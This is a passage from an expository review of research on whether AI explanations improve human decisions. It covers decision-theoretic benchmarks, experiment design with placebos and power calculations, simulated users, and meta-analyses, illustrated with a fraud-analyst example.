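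| Cost of releasing a fraud | Best fixed policy | Its average cost | Average cost with ideal use of the type | Value of the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Release all | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | Release all | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 4 | Block all | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 20 | Block all | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

If a released fraud costs 20 units, even type B is too risky to release, so the ideal reasoner blocks everything regardless of type.

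For such cases, Guo and colleagues propose repeating the calculation for every possible threshold (the probability of fraud at which the decision-maker switches from releasing to blocking) and reporting the lowest value. This is too pessimistic if every threshold is included. The type affects the decision only if the threshold is between 10% and 60%, so the lowest value in the example is 0, as it would be for almost any realistic information. The method becomes useful if the merchant can at least give a range for the costs, such as that a released fraud costs between one and four times as much as a blocked honest payment. It also works well for comparing two sources of information, because if one is at least as good at every threshold, the merchant can prefer it without knowing the costs.

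A utility function may not capture everything that matters in a decision. One reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure, and therefore grants the loan. The benchmark would count this as a worse decision. Another reader pointed out that radiologists who are liable for their decisions may refuse to use a tool they cannot review, however accurate it is. Hullman agrees that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the researcher has misspecified the decision problem, but suspects that most explainability papers are vague for less interesting reasons.

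### Estimating the ceiling from real data

The frequencies are easy to count when there are two types of payment, but every free-text review is different. An ideal reasoner who had seen each review once, together with the right answer, would know every answer and score 100%, so its score would be useless as a benchmark.

Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and treat each group as a single piece of information. For the sentiment experiment, they tried between 10 and 100 groups. They looked for the highest-scoring grouping for which the ideal reasoner did almost as well on new cases as on those used to calculate the frequencies.

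Grouping discards detail, so the true ceiling may be higher than the calculated one. Guo and colleagues recommend giving participants in later experiments the same coarse information, because people who see more detail could exceed the calculated ceiling. This is sound in theory, but no merchant will replace the payment details on the screen with a group number. Participants in both reanalysed experiments had read full reviews, so the amount attainable is an estimate, not a strict limit.

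The error matters most when the calculated value is small, because a researcher might abandon a promising task when the grouping was bad. Researchers can guard against this by comparing the result with the score of the best available model, since the ceiling is always at least as high as that model's score. Guo, Wu and colleagues use this idea in their method. They train a prediction algorithm on the information and the outcomes, let the ideal reasoner act on its probabilities, and check whether other algorithms give similar results.

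### What the analyst knows and the data do not

Suppose our analyst recognizes some regular customers. The analyst still blocks three quarters of type A, but these now include all the fraudulent ones. The score is 0.88, well above the supposed ceiling of 0.78. When people beat the benchmark, they know something the researcher left out of it.

The human-complementary value partly allows for this, because it includes people's decisions. Here, an ideal reasoner who saw both the decisions and the types would also score 0.88, so the human-complementary value would correctly be 0. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also holds that an AI's value to its user depends on the information the AI and the person have together, not on how informative the AI is alone. This matters in practice for chest X-rays, where Guo, Wu and colleagues found that each of five models contained information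 missing from radiologists' reports, and that the reports contained information missing from each model.

The method assumes that whatever people know will show up in their decisions, but a choice between blocking and releasing a payment reveals little. An analyst who is mildly suspicious but releases the payment looks the same in the data as one who noticed nothing. Asking people for a probability would reveal more.

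### One value for every explanation

Neither the theoretic value, R(X) − R(∅), nor the human-complementary value depends on which explanation a paper proposes. Each is the same for SHAP, a counterfactual or ten words highlighted at random. These values can show that a task is unsuitable for testing explanations, but not that one method is better than another or that any method works. Guo and colleagues accept this and treat both as checks to make before an experiment with people.

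Guo, Wu and colleagues have also tried to use the idea to design explanations. They apply Shapley's formula to the value of the information in a prediction, instead of to the prediction itself, to show which features supply information that people's own judgements lack. In their experiment, 421 people estimated house prices alone and then again with a model's help. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them, giving it information they lacked. With this model, ordinary SHAP values reduced people's errors by 5.9 percentage points, no more than the prediction alone did (6.0). When the display also highlighted the features that supplied the missing information, errors fell by 6.9 points.

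With a second model, which was about as accurate but used only the features that people understood, the same kind of display reduced errors by only 5.3 points. The researchers designed the models to differ and call the experiment a proof of concept. It also confirms that errors can fall by more than the human-complementary value. Averaged over the displays, people's errors fell by about 6 points with either model, although the models' predictions had human-complementary values of only 4.6 and 2.0 points. Presumably people's first guesses, like the nervous analyst's decisions, had faults that were easy to correct.

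### Whether people must be able to verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a simpler account, in which an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI says that a path to the exit exists, and explains this by drawing one. Finding a path is slow but following one with a finger is quick, so people can accept the answers they verify and spend their effort on the others. The check can only confirm an answer, because a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that no path exists. Whether a drawn path helps also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the AI says which one is closest, Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to that exit would not help, but drawing the shortest path to each of the three would.

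Feature attributions rarely let a person verify the AI's answer. The AI may have a plausible reason for a wrong answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise at the start, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The AI may also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this still has to solve the problem from scratch. According to Fok and Weld, whether an explanation is faithful matters much less than whether it lets a person verify the answer. A valid path through a maze proves the answer even if the AI found it in some other way.

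They support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. They look for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In the five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the pair achieved complementary performance. In 21 of the other 24 tasks it did not, and in the remaining three it did so both with and without explanations.

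The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves, and the five successes all involve mazes or questions with checkable answers. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the explanations helped because they were verifiable or because the tasks were easy to check. Fok and Weld also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and suggest that a drawing of 90% of the path might be enough. If every explanation that helps counts as having made verification a little easier, no experiment could prove the theory wrong.

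Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without stating anything about the right answer, if it fits with what people already know and corrects for a mistake they tend to make. They treat verifiability as a requirement only for people with no relevant knowledge. That reads Fok and Weld's idea too narrowly, since even the maze requires people to know what a valid path is. The maze fits the decision-theoretic account well. The path is already in the maze, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from seeing it drawn, but drawing it saves a real person a lot of work.

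The two sides differ more clearly on tasks where nobody can verify the answer. Even an ideal reasoner who blocks type A misjudges 40% of those payments, and no explanation based on the type will reveal which ones. An explanation that reminded the analyst how risky type A is could still raise accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78. Fok and Weld would not count this as complementary performance, because a model that blocked all of type A would score 0.78 on its own. By the same standard, they list Lai and Tan's heatmaps as a failure, since people with heatmaps still did worse than the model. A paper that claims to improve analysts' decisions can therefore meet Guo and colleagues' standard but fail Fok and Weld's stricter one, which matters to a merchant that could let the model decide alone.

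On such tasks, both sides have reason to object to the usual measure of over-reliance, which counts every case in which a person follows a wrong output. Fok and Weld point out that two identical loan applications can turn out differently, so the same decision would count as appropriate for one and over-reliance for the other. They prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, given what the person could know at the time. By that standard, an analyst who follows a model's advice to block a type A payment has made no mistake, even if the payment turns out to be honest.

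## Designing an experiment with people

If analysts' decisions have room to improve, the next step is to test the explanation in an experiment. The result depends on what the researcher measures, what the comparison groups see, who takes part and how many decisions they make. These choices can matter as much as the explanation method. Two teams tested the same three methods on the same three fraud analysts and reached opposite conclusions about whether the model's score helped.

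### Choosing the outcome

Researchers usually record how participants rate the explanations, how well they predict the model's output, or how well they make the real decision. Ratings and predictions are easier to collect, but the explanation that scores best on them may not be the one that leads to better decisions.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected all three for one simulated AI. The AI classified photographs of meals by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates it had identified as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's answer and explanations.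 Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Share who preferred it after predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Share who preferred it after deciding | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test gave no reason to choose either explanation. People who made real decisions preferred the lists, but they accepted the AI's wrong answers more often with the lists than with the similar plates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly because the AI was usually right, so the plates are the better choice mainly where the AI's errors would be serious. People who only made predictions preferred the plates, so their preference did not reliably indicate what people would like when making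 decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from effort. People predicting an AI's answer have to study its explanation, but people making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. When 11 other people thought aloud while deciding, eight preferred the plates, like the people who had predicted. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more closely, so a researcher who wants to see normal behaviour should not ask people to think aloud. The two main experiments also differed in other ways, and the people who predicted, for example, already knew the true fat content. But the team repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

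### A careful test of prediction

Prediction tests suit papers that claim only that their methods help people understand a model, but these tests are easy to design badly. LIME's display includes an estimate of the model's output, so participants who see the display for the payment they are asked about can read off the answer. If the model is usually right, participants can also do well by judging the payment themselves and ignoring the model.

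Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids both problems. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions, without seeing explanations for the new inputs. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so guessing the true answer did not help. In a second test, counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input with the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input.

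Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about film reviews and census records, with five kinds of explanation. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 20, but by only 1 point on the reviews. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on the altered inputs by 9.5 points, with an interval from 1 to 18. None of the other changes was statistically significant. The main results include 20 comparisons, made by grouping the same predictions in two ways, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance. The two significant results are therefore encouraging but not strong evidence.

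Participants gave high ratings to a display that combined several explanations, but it improved their accuracy on the census records by only 0.3 points. More generally, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly.

One paper says that only the explanations could have caused an improvement between its two rounds of testing. But participants saw the same examples in both rounds, and no control group repeated the test without explanations. Most of the changes were close to zero, so practice probably did not help much, but a control group would have shown whether it did.

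### What each comparison can show

An experiment on analysts' decisions can have up to four groups. One sees only the payment details. The other three also see the model's score. Of these, the AI-only control gets nothing else, the placebo group gets something that looks like an explanation but contains no relevant information, and the last group gets the real explanation.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
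|---|---|
| Score only and no help | The score changes decisions |
| Real explanation and no help | The score and explanation together change decisions |
| Real explanation and score only | Adding the explanation changes decisions |
| Placebo and score only | Adding anything that looks like an explanation changes decisions |
| Real explanation and placebo | The content of the explanation matters |

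To show that explanations help, an experiment has to compare people who see a model's predictions and explanations with people who see only the predictions. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize an experiment in which five anaesthetists were better at spotting patients at risk of low oxygen when they had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. The experiment compared them only with anaesthetists who had no model, so the predictions alone could have caused the whole improvement.

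An experiment also needs a placebo to show that the content of the explanations helps. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, randomly highlighted words produced most of the gain that real heatmaps did. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that a group without explanations is a poor control for satisfaction ratings too, because nearly any explanation will satisfy users more than none.

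In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same team, Shymanski, Brue and Sen, tested whether people rate useful explanations differently from placebos. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which others should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One third saw nothing more, and another third also saw a placebo, such as a statement that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest also saw a reason, for example that people with long lifespans should file later because their monthly payments will be higher. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

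In these new cases, people who had seen reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for those who had seen no explanation. The advantage was clear over the placebo group (p = 0.0025) but less certain over the group with no explanation (p = 0.07). The group that saw reasons also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either other group.

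Satisfaction with the AI did not show which explanations were useful. Shymanski and colleagues found equivalent average satisfaction ratings for real and placebo explanations, meaning they could rule out a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. They could establish neither a difference nor equivalence in people's ratings of how well the practice had prepared them and how much the explanations had helped. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings on both. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on satisfaction with the AI, but weaker evidence against ratings in general. The researchers also wrote the explanations to teach a rule they knew, which is easier than explaining a fraud model with SHAP.

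A placebo can also show how well people do using the rest of the screen. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 online participants bar charts of feature attributions for two models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model had been trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Participants had to say which would be more accurate in New York.

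| Source of the bars | Correct, version with 19 features | Correct, version with 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

SHAP seems to add nearly 12 points over guessing, but only about 7 over the placebo, which was a set of random bars. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people who saw random bars simply picked the model with the smaller error on the screen, although the instructions warned against this. That rule would have been right in five of the ten cases in the first version and six of ten in the second, almost exactly matching the placebo group's scores. In the second version, people who saw bars from ridge regression, a simple linear model, did much worse than people who saw random ones. Every group saw bars,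 so the experiment does not show whether SHAP was better than showing no bars.

Researchers disagree about what a placebo should contain. Shymanski and colleagues used a placebo that restated facts participants already had, and they think random or false explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline. A random list can point analysts to the wrong details, so a real list could beat it merely by not misleading them. But people may notice that a restatement tells them nothing new. It seems sensible to make the placebo look as much like the real explanation as possible, and to keep the AI-only group to check whether the placebo did harm.

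An explanation that outperforms a placebo may still have helped only by pointing people to good evidence about the payment. A stricter control would highlight details that an experienced analyst picked without seeing the model's score.

### Two experiments with the same analysts

The two experiments at the merchant show how much the rest of the design can matter. In both, the analysts worked with the payment details alone, then with the score, then with explanations from SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME. Jesus and colleagues used 200 payments for each of the first two conditions and 300 for each method. Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 payments for every condition and added two placebos, one listing random features of the payment and the other listing obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in its timestamp.

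They also replaced accuracy, because it counts all mistakes equally, with "regret", the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. They assumed that releasing a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, and that blocking an honest one costs 0.8 times its value on average. The second figure combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. The times in the table include ten minutes for each payment that an analyst passed to a senior colleague.

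| What analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Share of fraud caught, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Regret | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 |
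| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them more accurate, and explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to their more realistic design, which had a 15% fraud rate instead of 50% and gave analysts the option to escalate.

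The fraud rate cannot have produced the contrast just by changing how much each kind of mistake counts towards accuracy. At the error rates that Jesus and colleagues report, accuracy on a queue with 15% fraud would be about 77% with the details, 72% with the score and 78% to 81% with explanations, so the score would still look harmful. The analysts must have behaved differently in the second experiment, perhaps because they expected less fraud or could escalate difficult payments. They also had more experience with the display. All of this changed at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

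The measured effect of explanations differs less between the two experiments than the measured effect of the score. If we treat the decisions as independent, the 95% interval for SHAP's effect on accuracy, compared with the score alone, is about 0 to 18 points in the first experiment and −5 to 4 points in the second. A gain of two or three points would fit both. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the first team, Jesus and colleagues, found a significant benefit from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues say the improvement over the score alone was not significant.

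The choice of outcome affects which method looks best. LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest regret. With LIME, analysts blocked fewer payments than with the score alone, so they stopped fewer honest customers but released more fraud. The differences in regret were not significant, but a merchant that chose a method by accuracy could easily choose the wrong one. The score's benefit is also smaller when measured in money. The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points but reduced regret by only 0.6, because it mainly helped analysts approve honest payments and did not help them catch more fraud.

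Both teams introduced the conditions in the same order for every analyst. Jesus and colleagues wanted the analysts to get used to new information gradually, but a fixed order makes it hard to separate the effect of the score or an explanation from the effect of practice. In the second experiment, the analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and were slowest with it, and they saw the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanations, in which case the delay might fade with use. Rotating the order between analysts, or mixing the conditions at random, would reduce the problem.

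The analysts' ratings again did not match how well they decided. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They also rated the available information much lower when they saw a placebo, so they did recognize bad explanations, but they decided about as well with placebos as with real explanations.

Even with real analysts and real payments, the task differed slightly from the job. One analyst found it less stressful, and some checked the explanations more thoroughly than they might have at work. The analysts also didn't get the feedback on mistakes that they would normally receive. In other professions, the real decision-makers may be too difficult to recruit at first. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study of how conferences match papers with reviewers. The researchers began with substitute users and a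 simplified task but worked with an expert on peer review. After such a study, the method still needs to be tested with the real users.

Experiments with this many controls are unusual. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) examined 607 explainability papers that included a user study. They found that most fell short on basics such as a baseline, a placebo, reproducibility and a discussion of limitations, and that the participants and tasks were little like those in real use. A user study therefore does not necessarily test a paper's claim any better than automatic scores do.

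### How many decisions an experiment needs

In the earlier example with two types of payment, an explanation could raise accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78 at most. The standard formula for the number of decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the "power" of the experiment). For 0.76 and 0.78, n is about 6,900. At a minute per payment, the two groups together would take 230 hours. Larger effects need far fewer decisions, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A rise to 0.80 needs about 1,700 per group and a rise to 0.86 only about 240.

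The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person are usually not. A group that happens to include several excellent analysts will do well whatever is on the screen. If each analyst works in only one group and makes m decisions, the researcher has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between one analyst's decisions, in terms of whether they are right. With 100 decisions per analyst and a correlation of just 0.05, the total is about 41,000 decisions per group, or more than 400 analysts in each.

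Papers that treat several answers from the same person as independent can make their results seem more certain than they are. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's advice (p = 0.02). The test appears to treat all 2,016 answers as independent, although the advice-only group contained only 19 people.

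The merchant experiments avoided most of this problem by having every analyst work under every condition, so a skilled analyst raised accuracy in all the conditions. But analysts can also differ in how they respond to explanations. In interviews after the second experiment, one said they would stop using explanations that did not make sense, while another carefully double-checked them. Having these three analysts review more payments would give a more precise answer about them, but finding out how analysts in general respond would require more analysts. An answer about these three may be enough for the merchant, since they were all the analysts it had available.

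### What a null result leaves open

A small experiment will usually miss a small benefit. With 500 independent decisions per group, a real rise in accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78 would be significant at the 5% level only about 12% of the time. To reach significance, the measured gain would have to be at least 5 points, more than twice the true one. A small experiment can therefore lead researchers to exaggerate a benefit or wrongly conclude that there is none.

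Amarasinghe and colleagues accurately report in their abstract that they found "no evidence" that the explanations added anything. Their later statement that explanations "do not provide incremental benefit" is too strong for the accuracy results, which are compatible with both a gain of two points and serious harm. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations. Each condition included only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the difference may be due to chance, but a merchant would want to know about it before installing the software. There is better evidence that explanations slowed the analysts down, with significant differences for SHAP, TreeInterpreter and the three methods combined.

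To show that an explanation makes no worthwhile difference, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would be worthwhile, then collect enough data to rule it out. Shymanski and colleagues did this for ratings, using a limit of half a point. Ruling out a change in accuracy of two percentage points in either direction would take about 7,800 independent decisions per group if the true difference were zero. Choosing a task on which people have more to gain is often more practical.

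### Simulated users as a first stage

Researchers who cannot test every explanation on people can test them in a computer simulation first. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a machine-learning model, or "agent", to stand in for the participant. The agent gets the information a participant would see and the right answers for a set of practice cases. They then measure its accuracy on new cases and repeat the process with another explanation method. If the agent does much better with one method, that method's explanations contain more usable information about the answer.

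They tried this on three tasks: predicting a model's output, predicting whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting faults in a model's training data. Where the agents did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people showed a similar difference.

In all three tasks, the right answer is a fact about the model, which the agent cannot inspect directly. The analyst instead has to decide whether the payment is fraudulent. An ideal agent that saw all of the payment's details would, like the ideal reasoner, learn nothing from a list of reasons. A simulation of the fraud decision could therefore lead researchers to reject an explanation that would help a hurried analyst.

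A test with a simulated agent could approve an explanation that would not help people. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave out cognitive biases, and warn against using the agent's accuracy to predict how well people will do. An agent could learn to compare a list of ingredients with the photograph every time and notice when the AI had mistaken beets for bacon, but many people who saw such lists accepted the AI's answer anyway. Simulations like these also cannot show whether an explanation takes too long to read or makes people overconfident.

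*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) presents a related method, XAIsim2real, which simulates a user study to identify which properties of explanations matter for a task and whether improving one worsens another. The researchers validated it in a setting they chose to produce strong signals, with simple rules for the AI's decisions. This shows that the method can detect a clear trade-off, but not how well it would detect a weak one in a real fraud model.

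Language models can also simulate the user, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can do the task without using the explanations. A language model might know enough about fraud to guess a payment's score from its details alone, and its success would then not be evidence that the explanation helped. Researchers should also run the simulated user without explanations, just as an experiment with analysts needs a group that sees only the score.

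## What experiments on decisions have found

On average across experiments, people who see an AI's prediction with an explanation decide slightly better than people who see the prediction alone, probably by about one percentage point. A few experiments found much larger benefits, mostly on tasks where the explanation let people check the AI's answer quickly.

### The average effect

The most useful average comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 papers. All the studies measured how often people made the right choice in tasks with a correct answer. Haag excluded tests in which people predict the model's output, and experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions. The two experiments at the merchant used this second design, so they would not have qualified.

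The studies used different tasks, so Haag expressed every difference in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the spread of accuracy among individual participants.

| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
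| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, without the high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The size of 0.09 in percentage points depends on how much accuracy varies between participants. If the standard deviation is 10 points, 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, or nine more correct decisions in every thousand. In one large experiment described below, the standard deviation among people with AI help was 5 or 6 points, so 0.09 would be about half a point.

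The first row of the table shows the combined effect of a score and an explanation, which is easy to mistake for the effect of the explanation alone. Suppose fraud analysts are right 70% of the time without help, and the average effects apply to them with a spread of 10 points. With the score and an explanation, they would be right about 75.2% of the time. A paper that compared only these two groups could report that its "explainable AI" raised accuracy by five points. But with the score alone, analysts would be right about 74.3% of the time, so the explanation would account for less than a fifth of the gain. This split is rough because Haag's two averages come from partly different studies. Haag also warns against reading the first comparison as evidence about explanations.

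Haag assessed the risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomized trials, which covers, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Their results suggest that weaker studies exaggerate the benefit of explanations, although four high-risk studies are not many. The low-risk studies, taken alone, have not established a benefit, but they do not show that it is zero, since the interval for their result includes 0.09.

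The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated effects on performance, compared with showing the prediction alone, were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, but the interval for counterfactuals is wide, from −0.26 to 0.21. The result is therefore of very little help to a merchant choosing between a counterfactual and a list of SHAP values.

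### Reviews of people working with AI

A better-known review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), compared how well people and AI did together with how well each did alone. It collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and every experiment reported all three results. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

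The combination of people and AI beat both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. People were right 81% of the time on photographs of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People were right 55% of the time on fake hotel reviews, the AI again 73% and the two together only 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

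AI explanations made no significant difference in this review. A table in the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), lists the gain over people alone as 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may want to put less emphasis on explanations.

The comparison is too weak to support that advice. It is mostly between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had harder tasks or weaker models. The 95% intervals, 0.51 to 0.73 and 0.52 to 0.78, are also too wide to rule out an effect as small as Haag's 0.09. The review does show that explanations have not been enough to make people with AI perform reliably better than the AI alone.

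The same team's newer review shows how fragile such comparisons are. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI improved more over people working without it when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This appears to contradict the earlier review, but the team tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and describes the analysis as exploratory. Because the baseline is people without any AI, an experiment with explanations could also show a larger gain because its AI gave better answers.

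### Help when the AI is right, harm when it is wrong

The clearest null result comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They noticed that earlier experiments reporting a benefit had used an AI much more accurate than the participants. In that situation, as with Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, people can become more accurate just by following the AI more. They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews, which participants had to classify as positive or negative, and on 65% of the questions from a law school admission test.

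The study recruited 1,626 online workers and ended up with about 100 in each group. The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. On the reviews, other groups also saw highlighted words, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. On the law questions, they saw short written arguments for the AI's answer. Some displays also presented the case for the second most likely answer.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words that favoured the AI's answer. From the reported figures, the 95% interval for the effect of the highlights runs from a loss of about 2.5 percentage points to a gain of about half a point, which comes close to ruling out a worthwhile improvement on this task. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, and the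 researcher's highlights did no better than LIME's.

The small overall effect hides two larger ones. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The net result of such a display depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation adds 2 points to people's accuracy on cases where the AI is right and takes away 10 points where it is wrong:

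| Accuracy of the AI | Net effect on people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% | −1.6 points |
| 84% | +0.1 points |
| 95% | +1.4 points |

The same explanation could therefore look harmful, useless or helpful in three papers that differed only in their models. A paper that reports only participants' average accuracy should at least also report it separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

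The book reviews were an exception, because highlighting the words behind the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who learned to rely on the AI less.

Participants also described how they had used the AI. In a sample of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they did so to check the AI's reasoning. Some had used the highlights to read faster, which could be valuable in a busy job but would not show up in accuracy.

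The experiment has two limits as a test of explanation methods. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, discussed earlier, suggests that the review task left little room for improvement. On the law questions, the researchers supplied the arguments instead of the model, adapting them from a test-preparation book and writing their own for the wrong answers. That part of the experiment therefore tested the effect of a plausible justification, not of an accurate description of how the AI reached its answer.

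More recent experiments have mostly found no clear gain in accuracy either. One was Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' comparison of eight versions of SHAP. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports another, which tested concept-based explanations on 104 people playing blackjack. The AI recommended a move, and some participants also saw the concepts behind it, such as the total value of their cards. Some could change a concept and see whether the recommendation changed. Explanations brought people's moves closer to the AI's recommendations but did not significantly increase their accuracy. However, the eight groups had only about 13 people each, so a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. The paper also reports a study with 12 skin specialists,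 but all of them had explanations, so it cannot show what the explanations added.

### Whether explanations expose a biased model

In a randomized trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal when a model is relying on the wrong thing. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients described in short case histories had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI models in the trial were deliberately biased, including one that strongly favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps over the chest X-rays, and for the biased models these highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

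Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 when shown with heatmaps. The difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) was not significant, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have prevented some of the loss in accuracy, but most of it remained. With an unbiased model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them.

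Fok and Weld's account suggests that the heatmaps protected clinicians so little because a clinician who notices that the highlighted area is irrelevant still has to make the diagnosis unaided.

### Where explanations helped

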